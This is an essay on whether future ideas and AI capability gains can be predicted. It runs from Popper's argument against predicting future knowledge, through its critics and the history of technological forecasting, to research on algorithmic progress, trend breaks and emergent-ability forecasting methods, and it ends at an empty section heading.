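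The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books and found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He also doubted that anyone could calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle, because no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information. But he disagreed with Popper about free will and thought him too ready to treat problems as insoluble. Popper had made a guess about future knowledge himself when he suggested that science might never understand the origin of life.

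Scientific American describes a more general theorem by the physicist David Wolpert, which applies to any device, however powerful, that makes inferences about the universe it is in. The proof resembles the liar paradox. If someone asks the device whether its answer to this very question will be "no", then both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The theorem applies to observing the present and examining records of the past as well as to predicting the future. Historians still know a great deal about the past, so a limit of this kind leaves plenty of room for forecasting.

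### MacIntyre and the wheel

The best-known illustration of premise 2 is in *After Virtue* (1981), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who credits it to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that explaining the wheel amounted to inventing it, so nobody is going to invent it later.

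MacIntyre says the argument covers only radically new concepts, so successful predictions of inventions don't refute it. Jules Verne, for example, wrote about flying machines before anyone built a practical aeroplane, but MacIntyre argues that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two. He also distinguishes a rationally grounded prediction from a story that happens to come true.

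This reply preserves the argument but narrows its scope. Someone who had seen a log roll downhill could perhaps have described a wheel as a slice of log that turns on a stick, which would make even the wheel a combination of familiar things. The more inventions turn out to be combinations, the fewer the argument covers. Forecasters may still miss a combination because there are too many to check, but that is a practical difficulty rather than a logical one.

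MacIntyre's second argument uses a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church, which shows that no program can decide, for every statement in arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. The inference fails for the same reason as the arguments from Rice's theorem. The program needs to identify only some of the statements that have proofs, and it can do that by searching for proofs and reporting the ones it finds.

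He also claims that nobody could have rationally predicted Turing's proof, on which much of computing science rests, and that the later work depending on it was therefore unpredictable too. The first claim is plausible if it refers to the details of the proof. But David Hilbert had publicly posed the problem in 1928, and Church and Turing solved it independently in 1936. Someone who knew how many good logicians were working on such questions could reasonably have expected an answer within a few decades, and later research depended more on having an answer than on Turing's specific proof.

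According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, MacIntyre finds four sources of unpredictability in human affairs: radical innovation, decisions that people have not yet made, their attempts to outguess one another, and small accidents. None of them requires the world to be undetermined. MacIntyre imagines computers that simulate human behaviour and points out that they could not predict radical innovation either, even though every movement in them would have a mechanical explanation.

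MacIntyre had drawn a stronger conclusion in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that social events lack the predictability that scientific explanation requires. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), Taylor agreed with much of this but thought the argument did not need unpredictability. Taylor held that many human events are hard to predict because people's understanding of themselves is part of what makes the events what they are. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), Morrison rejected MacIntyre's position, noting that it would make social science impossible.

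*After Virtue* also considers whether the argument undermines itself. If nobody can predict radical innovation, then nobody can rule out that next year a genius will invent a way to predict it. MacIntyre concedes that he cannot disprove this possibility and says only that he cannot make sense of the suggestion.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch separates prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, as when an astronomer uses the theory of gravity to work out when a comet will return. A prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet, such as the content of future discoveries. Deutsch's example of prophecy is Albert Michelson's statement in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws. Quantum theory and relativity both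 appeared in the following two decades.

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical change, uses "prediction" and "prophecy" differently from Deutsch. For Turchin, a "scientific prediction" is a way to test a theory, often against historical data, and a "prophecy" is any unconditional statement about what will happen. A well-founded date for the next eclipse seems to be a prophecy in Turchin's sense, though it is clearly a prediction in Deutsch's.

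Deutsch's version is worse for forecasters, because he doesn't think that adding probabilities turns a prophecy into a prediction. He says that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they did not consider them unlikely. He contrasts Russian roulette, where the outcome is a matter of chance, with the future of civilisation, which depends on what people think and do, including how they solve problems they don't yet know they have. This is close to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. But Deutsch's view is a claim about evidence, and Popper's proof does not establish it.

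### Whether the premise is true by definition

David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, argues that premise 2 is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know but that nobody knows now, then nobody knows any of it now. Gordon compares this to a professor telling a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. That reason is a truism, and it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer. Likewise, Popper's logic doesn't show that people will learn anything new.

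Gordon expects important new knowledge to keep arriving and would bet on it, as would almost anyone who has looked at the last few centuries. Popper's conclusion needs this expectation as an extra premise, but it is a forecast about history based on the trend of past discoveries.

Philosophers have argued about Popper's reasoning for decades. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and Alexander Rosenberg wrote about scientific innovation and the limits of social prediction in 1993. In 2004, Eerik Lagerspetz defended the argument against some of its critics but held that it is itself based on a weak form of historicism. The argument's need for the extra premise is one reason someone might think so.

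Gordon's other objection is that a person can be ignorant of most of the future and still know some facts about it. Capitalism could be doomed even if nobody can foresee every important development. But anyone who claims to know that it is doomed has to show that no future discovery could rescue it. An upper limit on the number of 70-year-olds in 40 years meets a similar standard, because no discovery can add people to a generation born 30 years ago. It is hard to see how a Marxist could show anything similar about an economic system.

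### Masrani, Daniel and long-range forecasts

Longtermists hold that improving the very distant future is one of the most important things people can do now. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Vaden Masrani uses Popper's argument against them, claiming that Popper proved that long-range forecasts about humanity are impossible.

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised several objections in an online debate about Masrani's earlier criticism. He argued that climate policy also depends on things that are "impossible to predict" in Popper's sense, such as progress in batteries and renewable energy, yet few people conclude that planning for climate change is pointless. In his view, if conditional predictions are good enough for climate policy, longtermists can use them too. He therefore thought that forecasts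 about climate and about advanced AI differ only in degree.

Masrani replies that they do differ in kind, because climate science relies on laws and AI forecasts rely on trends. The law of gravity will still hold in 2061, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return that year. A trend can stop at any time. For example, a child who grows one foot in the first year of life and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. According to an account Masrani cites, the book *The Population Bomb* wrongly predicted famines in the 1970s because it assumed that population growth would continue and that no technical or social progress would occur.

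The famine forecast is a good example for Popper, since new knowledge helped to falsify it. But the distinction between laws and trends does not separate climate from AI, because the temperature in 2100 depends both on physical laws and on how much fuel people burn, which depends partly on what they invent. Climate scientists therefore estimate the warming for several possible emissions paths, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed. Daniel is right that forecasters can do this in other fields, and Masrani is right that it tells us less where fewer steps rest on known laws.

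The warning that trends stop is also separate from Popper's proof. It is based on how often extrapolation fails, which people can study by looking at how long different kinds of trend have lasted. Masrani accepts that extrapolation is sometimes reasonable and objects to extending a trend arbitrarily far. The remaining disagreement is about how far a trend can reasonably be extended, and it can't be settled by logic.

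### Content, existence, date and effect

One critic in the same debate pointed out that before tossing a coin, a person can predict that they will soon know the result and give heads a 50% chance. Masrani answered that this predicts only that people will know something, not what they will know. Saying that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics and general relativity is likewise different from describing the theory that does it.

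MacIntyre makes the same point about descriptions with an example. A chess player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. If someone tells him that his twin faced this position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the move his twin made, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop.

A forecast about a future idea can therefore have at least four targets. The search for a way to find longitude at sea shows how they differ. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 to anyone who could find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. John Harrison's sea watch met that standard on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62.

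| Target | The forecast in 1714 | Does logic rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How Harrison's watch will work | Yes, if the description requires a new concept |
| Existence | Somebody will solve the problem | No |
| Date | They will do it within 50 years | No |
| Effect | Navigators will know their longitude to half a degree | No |

Nobody in 1714 could have fully described Harrison's watch without designing it. But logic doesn't rule out every prediction, even about the content of future ideas. Researchers testing a drug don't know what they will learn, but they can list the possible answers and give each a probability, as with a coin toss. Somebody may also guess a future theory correctly without being able to show that it is right. Popper's argument rules out having future knowledge early, and it applies most clearly to ideas that nobody can yet put into words.

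People could forecast that a solution would be found because they could already state the problem and knew of ways to attack it. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who compares local noon with the time at a known port can calculate the longitude. To keep the error within half a degree, or two minutes of time, on a six-week voyage, the clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. Isaac Newton told Parliament that no one had yet made such a watch for use at sea. Astronomers had a rival method based on the position of the Moon, which also became practical in the 1760s. With two promising methods, a forecaster could be more confident that at least one would work than that a particular one would.

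Forecasts of existence can be wrong, because some problems have no solution. People spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, for example. People can also make such forecasts only about problems they can state. Nobody in the Stone Age could have predicted a solution to the longitude problem, because nobody had the concept of longitude. They could still have predicted that their descendants would invent something surprising.

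MacIntyre accepts that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. This is evidence that people can forecast when a problem will be solved without knowing what the solution will be. Suppose people worked on 40 comparable problems for an average of ten years each and solved 20 of them. That is 20 solutions in 400 problem-years, or about 5% a year. If the same rate applies to a new problem, the chance of a solution is 40% within ten years and 64% within twenty. If a second group with an equal and independent chance also works on the problem, the chance of a solution within ten years rises to 64%.

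Deutsch would object that old problems are no guide to a new one, because people solve problems by thinking, not by chance. He may be right about a given problem, but the probabilities are still useful, at least for problems like those in the sample, if people solved on time about 40% of the problems given a 40% chance.

The effect of an idea can be the easiest or the hardest of the four to forecast. Parliament specified the accuracy it wanted before anyone had a method that achieved it. Physical laws can also limit the effect of every possible invention of a certain kind. Sadi Carnot's 1824 work on steam engines led to the result that no engine can turn more than a share 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. At 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 40%.

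Forecasters can know a limit of this kind without knowing how close people will get to it. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists already knew that atomic nuclei held enormous amounts of energy, and few people understood the subject better than Rutherford, but he lacked an idea for releasing that energy on a large scale. Leo Szilard thought of one, the nuclear chain reaction, soon after reading a newspaper report of the speech.

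## Whether unpredictable ideas make AI progress unpredictable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 essay that breakthroughs look distant even to experts until shortly before they happen. Rutherford's remark about moonshine is one of his examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

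In Yudkowsky's view, people who say a technology is "fifty years" away usually mean that they can't see how to build it, and that feels much the same whether the missing idea is two years away or fifty. A breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else tends to find out late. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools, although better tools can turn a field's hardest work into a student's weekly exercise in about five years. Yudkowsky concluded that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning no sign so clear that people could act on it without fear of looking foolish.

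Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Only two answered, though most of the panel had just agreed that general AI was very far off. One said that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Programs then scored 50% to 60%. The forecast seems to have held, but not by much, since a program passed 90% in 2019.

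The historical anecdotes are a weak sample, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which experts were too pessimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, was too optimistic when he predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Errors in both directions fit the claim that experts can't tell when breakthroughs will come, but not the idea that breakthroughs usually come earlier than experts expect. Yudkowsky also accepts that people can sometimes predict timing a year or two ahead, which may be enough warning for a company to strengthen its safeguards.

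### Three ideas and who saw them coming

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier networks mostly read text one word at a time, while a transformer uses attention to compare all the words in a passage at once. Eight researchers introduced it in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, mainly as a better way to translate. Attention dated from 2014. In 2016, a group including one of the eight built a small network that relied on attention and did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A well-informed person could have guessed that attention would become more important. The eight planned to try their design on images and sound, but did not predict programs that write software.

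Step-by-step prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In 2022 Wei and other Google researchers reported that it raised PaLM's score on school maths problems from 18% to 57%. Players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, had stumbled on it in 2020. The technique helped only very large models and often made small ones worse, so someone who thought of it in 2018 and tried it on the models available then would probably have given up.

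The third idea is to train a model by reinforcement, rewarding it when a long chain of reasoning ends in a correct answer. OpenAI announced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. In November 2023, journalists had reported on an OpenAI project to improve mathematical reasoning. That report gave outsiders a hint almost a year before the announcement, while OpenAI employees had access to the project's results.

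Some version of each idea was therefore public before it changed what AI models could do, but most people missed how large the effect would be. The effect was still hard to foresee, because a forecaster in 2016 would have had to pick out attention from hundreds of other promising proposals, most of which people have since forgotten.

### Many ideas and one trend

The main reply is that a forecaster doesn't have to predict individual ideas, because AI progress comes from many ideas whose effects average out. Suppose the gains from different ideas are independent and each varies by about as much as its own average. The total from n ideas then varies by about 1/√n of its average, so progress varies from year to year by about 10% with 100 ideas a year and by about 50% with four.

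Averaging works badly if a few ideas are much bigger than the rest. Suppose ordinary ideas make training three times as efficient every year and, about once a decade, one idea multiplies efficiency by a further 20. Efficiency then triples in nine years out of ten and rises sixtyfold in the other. A forecast based on the long-run average of about fourfold a year would be somewhat too high for most years and far too low for the year of the big idea.

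The best evidence for the reply comes from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 of them. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift, which is a steady trend plus a random shock each year. If yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's shock, with standard deviation K. A forecaster who estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the trend τ years ahead has a typical error of

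K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from the forecaster's error in estimating μ, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With K = 0.1 and μ estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error is 0.11 after one year, 0.32 after five and 0.55 after ten. An error of 0.55 means the cost forecast is off by a factor of 1.7.

Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts from past dates, using only the data from before each date, and compared their errors with the formula. The errors grew faster than the simple version of the formula predicts, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Once they allowed for this, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. This method could have indicated how far the cost of solar panels was likely to stray from its trend, even though no forecaster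 could have described the ideas that would make the panels cheaper.

The result may not apply to AI. Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of existing technologies with a clear record of improvement, rather than the appearance of new abilities. They also assumed that μ stays constant.

### Few large gains or many small ones

Researchers disagree about whether AI progress has come mostly from small ideas. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. They estimated that the transformer, a single idea, cut the compute needed by a factor of between 3 and 46, while all advances between 2012 and 2023 cut it by a factor of about 22,000. On their estimates, the transformer contributed 11% to 38% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and other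 ideas contributed the rest.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements from the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. When they compared the transformer with the older design at several sizes, its advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models, they estimated that the improvements they studied gave a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

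A small difference in scaling laws can have this effect. Suppose the part of the loss above its floor falls as C^(−0.05) with an old design and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, and the two curves cross at compute C₀. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs C₀ × (C/C₀)^1.2, so the new design's advantage is

(C/C₀)^0.2.

The new design's advantage is a factor of 4 at a thousand times C₀, 16 at a million times and 63 at a billion times. Someone who tested both designs only at small scale would have thought the new one a minor improvement, but they could have forecast the larger gains by measuring the slopes. So people may be able to predict an idea's effects once it exists, even if nobody could have predicted the idea.

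Small ideas do add up when model size is fixed. In a public contest to train a small transformer to a target loss, volunteers cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 over about twenty successive records, or about 13% per record on average. A forecaster could have extended that trend with some confidence. But everyone in the contest started from a transformer, so its results are weak evidence of how often an idea as big as the transformer comes along.

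### Tasks with no trend to extend

The averaging reply depends on a record of past progress, which doesn't exist for abilities that no model has yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level and poor for tasks it can't do at all. One example is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that omits question answering, programming and mathematics.

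Erdil suggests reasoning from the human brain instead. Brains show that some learning method can do everything people do, and evolution found it with at most about 10⁴⁵ computing operations, by a rough physical bound. AI researchers had used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in total. If they start from 10³⁰, the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any power of ten up to 10⁴⁵, and their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they have about a 3 in 15 chance, or 20%, of finding such a method by then. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 3 in 19, or 16%. Erdil halves the figure to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, because engineers can make up for a worse method with more compute.

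This is a forecast with dates for an idea that nobody can describe, so it directly answers the claim that such forecasts are impossible. But it is very fragile, because it depends almost entirely on treating each power of ten as equally likely, and no record of similar searches supports that choice.

### Breaks in the trend

If unpredictable ideas average out, a trend fitted before a big idea should still hold afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. The measures included the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the length of the tasks that models complete half the time.

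On three of the four measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then followed a trend two to three times as steep. Developers were also giving models more compute at the time of use during the same months, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gain. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no break. Epoch AI points out that the other three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

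So a small group of related ideas seems to have changed the trend rather than averaging out with other ideas, at least for some skills. A forecaster could draw the second line only after reasoning models had appeared. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so even in April 2026 the researchers couldn't say exactly how fast progress had become.

A later break appeared in pretraining loss, the smoothest measure of progress in the field. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, nine months brings a larger drop than five years did at the old rate. A forecaster who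 had extended the earlier trend by date would have badly overestimated later losses. The break doesn't contradict scaling laws, which relate loss to compute rather than to date.

### The faster pace at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

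A change of that size is very different from the shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model. Suppose a score had risen 10 points a year with yearly shocks of 2 points, and a forecaster had five years of data. Their simple formula gives a typical error of 2.2 points one year ahead and 3.3 points two years ahead. If the pace then rises to 19 points a year, the forecast is 9 points too low after one year, about four times the typical error, and 18 points too low after two years, about five times the typical error.

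The estimate is uncertain, however, and others have read the same scores differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a sudden jump at the release of Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a steeper line.

| Reading of the scores | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
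| dprkay, with a jump and a new slope | 1.6 |
| dprkay, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.7 |

People outside the company had less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had thought it too early to tell. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so even readers of the published report must rely on METR's judgement.

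The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and that its staff are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a simpler explanation. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

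If that is right, the second break was partly forecastable, because anyone who had seen what the idea did for OpenAI could have expected something similar at its competitors. But OpenAI's loss figures make this explanation seem incomplete. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement stage, yet at OpenAI it began falling about seven times faster in 2026. However, those figures come from a different company and measure loss on OpenAI's own code, so a greater share of code in the training data could explain some of the change.

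### When AI helps to produce the ideas

If AI systems do much of the research, the number of ideas a year can grow quickly. With more ideas, progress should vary less around its trend, but the trend then depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers would need to double the overall pace. Because training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

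rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute),

so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Such reports may be too high, though. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos earlier in the year, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. By the same formula, that would speed up discovery by only about 26%.

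Small differences in this feedback lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the pace of research doubles after 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The pace would then become infinite after 24 months. If each doubling took 80% as long as the one before, this would take five years, and if each took just as long, it would never happen. Real research would hit physical limits first, but a forecaster who can't tell 50% from 80% can't give a useful date, even if the individual ideas average out perfectly.

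### Predicting the result without the moves

A forecaster may also be less able than the system whose behaviour they want to predict. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he proposed a story about a person of superhuman intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves by their own judgement, or they would have been champions themselves. They could still expect it to play well, because they knew its goal and how strong it was.

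Chess ratings put a number on this. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a draw as half a point. With a lead of 400 points, that is 91%, and nobody needs to foresee a single move to calculate it.

The same approach works for some hazards. An evaluator who has seen a model break into many simulated networks can estimate its chance of breaking into another without knowing what route it will take. But ratings come from many games under fixed rules, and a new kind of hazard has no such record. Defenders also need to know which route to close, and they can't learn that from a forecast that the model will find some way in.

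### Hazards that depend on unsettled facts

When a hazard depends on an unanswered question in mathematics or science, a forecaster could know exactly how skilled an AI model will be and still not know whether the model can cause the harm. Like picking a lock that has no weakness, the task may be impossible at any level of skill.

Lattice cryptography is a recent example. It protects data using problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results found by one of its internal Claude models, including a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰,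 while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found that the attack does not break the US standards based on lattices, but expects the attack to improve.

Whether a fast attack exists was never a matter of chance. Like a distant digit of pi, the answer was fixed before anyone knew it, so the uncertainty was epistemic. A forecaster could divide the question in two:

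P(attack by a given date) = P(one exists) × P(someone finds it by then, if it exists).

If there is a 20% chance that an attack exists and a 60% chance that a model would find it if it does, the chance that the model finds an attack is 12%. Better forecasts of AI skill improve only the second estimate. Even if the model were certain to find any attack that exists, the chance would be 20%.

A failed search lowers the first probability, but how far it should fall depends on how good the search was, which is hard to know. The same is true of a failed capability test. Cryptographers had studied the problem behind SIKE, a candidate for a US encryption standard, for about a decade when two mathematicians broke SIKE in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core and relied on a theorem published in 1997.

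## Measurement methods offered as the remedy, and how far ahead they see

No test of an AI model in 2021 could have shown whether an attack on SIKE existed. But current models that fail at a task may still provide useful evidence of how skilled the next model will be, and since 2023 researchers have tried several ways to extract it. The important facts about each method are how far beyond its own data it has predicted and how large its error was.

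### Counting rare successes

One approach is to have a small model try the same task thousands of times. If it succeeds at a rate p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing a success takes roughly 3/p attempts, so detecting a success rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts.

Sampling 30,000 short answers costs little, but 30,000 runs of 50 million tokens would cost $300,000 at AISI's average of $10 each. That many runs would probably catch a model with a 75% chance of succeeding at each step of a 32-step attack, because it would finish the attack about once in 10,000 attempts. A model with a 50% chance at each step would finish about once in 4 billion attempts, and catching it would cost more than $120 billion.

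Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned repeated sampling into a forecast. Their models retried each question until they had one or two correct answers, with a limit of 100,000 attempts. Dividing correct answers by attempts gave the success rate. To extrapolate it, they derived a curve from the scaling law for loss:

P = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

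where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. Each doubling of N then shrinks −ln P by the same factor. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and one with 2 billion succeeds once in 1,000. The value of −ln P has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the success rate will be 0.6% at 4 billion parameters, 2% at 8 billion and 5% at 16 billion. A forecaster could draw this curve while ordinary tests still showed mostly zeros.

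The experiment fitted the curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The best of the four forecasts was for a programming test, at 5.987% against a true rate of 5.990%. The others missed by 2%, 3% and 19% of the true rate, the last on a task of guessing a film from a row of emoji. The larger model took only about 2.6 times the training compute of the largest one in the fit, so the forecasts did not extend very far beyond the fitted models.

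Some abilities didn't follow the curve. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from its prompt, success rates grew faster and faster relative to the curve. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed 100,000 times in a row. Hu and colleagues call the faster growth "accelerated emergence" and consider it hard to predict. A chain of necessary steps can't explain it, because they proved that the hardest step eventually slows improvement. They suspect that a model can contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. If so, a curve fitted to the early successes would reflect the wrong mechanism, and the forecast would be too low.

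### Loss thresholds and shared abilities

Another possible marker is the loss threshold from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The researchers trained more than 30 models and found that models with equal loss scored about the same on 12 tests, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start, but scores on MMLU, C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

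Four rather different tests had the same threshold, which is encouraging because a forecaster might guess that a fifth test of similar difficulty would have it too. But the researchers made no forecasts, and the threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own training text.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. A general-ability factor accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. They then used the weaker models to fit S-shaped curves relating these factors to scores on harder tasks, and tested the curves on the stronger models.

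Ruan and colleagues' curves worked well on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They could often locate where scores would rise using models that scored only slightly above chance. Ruan and colleagues published the curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The curves remained accurate for Llama 3.1 405B, which took several hundred times as much training compute as the usual cutoff for models used to fit them.

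This reach is less impressive than it looks, because the method needs test scores from a model that has already been trained. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from its own scores on simpler tests. Their curves describe which abilities go together, so a forecaster who wants a date must first predict the factors from compute. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the factors rise by roughly the same amount each time compute doubles. But when *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* repeated the analysis on models after post-training, only one of the top three factors clearly rose with compute. Forecasts from compute would therefore be much less reliable for a skill that depends heavily on the other two.

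### Bringing the ability forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when they fine-tuned models on a task, scores began to rise in weaker models than when they only put a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this starting point to still weaker models. They fine-tuned many checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the shift in the starting point. They then extended the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

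They checked the result against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the loss at which they predicted the ability would appear was within 0.1 of the true value. Then they withheld the better checkpoints to find out how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, the ability appeared at 4.3 times the compute of the best model the forecast needed, and on school maths problems at 3.9 times. The figure was only 2.3 times for grammar and 1.9 times for common sense.

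An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 units below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. At that scale, a 0.15-unit drop in loss corresponds to a more than fourfold increase in model size. Nobody could check the forecast, because it was for a larger Llama 2 model that didn't exist.

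### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

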